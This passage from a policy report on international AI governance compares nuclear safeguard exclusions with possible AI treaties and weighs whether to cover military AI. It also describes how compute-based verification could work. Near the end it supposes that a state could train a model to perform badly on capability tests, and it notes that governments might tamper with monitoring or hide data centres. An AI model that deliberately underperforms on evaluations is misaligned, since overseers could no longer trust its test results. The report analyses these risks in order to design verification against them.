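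The convention shows that inspection is possible despite military secrecy. Governments agreed in advance on what an inspected country could hide and what it had to offer inspectors in return.

#### Partial exclusions in nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally tracks all nuclear material in these states. Paragraph 14 of its standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from these checks for a non-explosive military use, under several conditions.

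The state must first inform the IAEA and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

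No state used this provision in the treaty's first five decades, so nobody knows how well it works. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the IAEA on arrangements for nuclear-powered submarines. Critics worry that material that could, in some forms, be used in a bomb would go uninspected for a long time.

The United States has a much looser exclusion. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to accept safeguards, but it volunteered for inspections of civilian sites, partly to answer complaints that only other countries bore the burden of inspection. Its Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens reporting and access, took effect in 2009. The protocol excludes any application that would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places and information. The United States decides what qualifies and may use managed access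 where it lets inspectors in.

The American protocol made it easier to ask other countries to sign and gave the IAEA more information about a large civilian nuclear industry, but none about weapons work. This omission was acceptable in a treaty that already allowed the United States to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement on dangerous capabilities would have a different aim, and if it used the American wording, the most capable states could exclude the programmes that worried others most.

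Paragraph 14 is a better model because other states at least learn that excluded work exists and how large it is. The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because AI models can be copied. A kilogram of uranium in a submarine is no longer in a power station, but an army can copy a civilian model and leave the original in place. The IAEA's method of balancing quantities would therefore work better for chips and computing time than for models.

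### Whether future agreements should cover military AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) makes the most developed case for leaving military AI out of international governance. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. A certified country would have to apply agreed safety standards to AI developers within its borders. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of advanced chips to them. The proposal is based partly on civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each government oversees its airlines.

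An agreement that leaves out military AI is much easier to join. A defence ministry has less reason to block a treaty that does not affect it, and inspectors do not need access to secret sites. Security exclusions probably remove only a small share of frontier development today, so a civilian agreement could cover most of it. Governments could also add military rules later, once they had experience of working together.

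The argument against exempting states is that a model's danger does not depend on who trained it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes strict limits on large training runs that would bind governments as well as companies. If states were exempt, a government could stop its companies and continue the same work in a national laboratory. Its rivals would expect this and have little reason to restrain their own developers.

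Whether a civilian agreement is enough depends on what it is meant to prevent. It is enough for fraud, discrimination or unsafe consumer products, but the argument for binding states is stronger when the concern is loss of control or a race towards dangerous capabilities. Trager and colleagues' trade penalties would not stop a government from moving the riskiest work into excluded laboratories, because a country could keep its certificate while its army trained any model it wanted.

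A compromise would cover the training of all frontier models but exclude decisions about military use. A government would declare a large training run and accept safety checks on it without revealing which targets or missions the model was for. Governments would have to accept more scrutiny than they do under paragraph 14, because the IAEA does not examine what a submarine reactor can do. The law of armed conflict would still govern battlefield decisions.

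#### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Any agreement that covers state programmes needs a way to check them without giving away military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or a government defeated it, the others might still reveal a violation.

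Technical checks of this kind usually start with the host declaring its large data centres and the work they do. Monitoring devices then record a digital fingerprint of that work, a short code that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if someone altered the data. Inspectors later choose part of the work at random, and the host repeats it on a sealed computer that both sides trust. The computer reports only whether the result matches the fingerprint and whether the work stayed within the agreed limits.

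Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Both governments would have to trust the sealed computer, although each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The method also covers only declared computers, so finding secret ones would still depend on chip sales records, satellite images, intelligence and insiders willing to talk.

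Measuring the compute used to train a model is easier than testing what the model can do. A host could train its model to perform badly on a test, and the result could be sensitive. A rival would learn something valuable even from a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Early agreements could therefore verify compute first and leave capability tests to each state's own cleared experts, who would use agreed methods.

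### How the three cases would fare

In Case A, a civilian certification agreement would cover the company's training and testing of its model despite the sale to a defence ministry, as long as the agreement excluded only the ministry's use of the model.

Case B would fall outside a civilian-only agreement if the ministry did the extra training itself. Under a rule based on paragraph 14, the ministry would report which model it had adapted and how much compute the work took, but not what the new version was for. Other states would know that the new version existed, but not whether the ministry had removed the original model's safeguards, unless the agreement also required a test.

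The choice between the two kinds of agreement matters most in Case C. A civilian-only agreement might not cover the model at all if the state trained it for military work. An agreement that bound states would require the state to declare the training run, and monitoring devices could check the declared compute. If the state trained the model in an undeclared data centre, other members would need something like a challenge inspection, and enough evidence to name the building.
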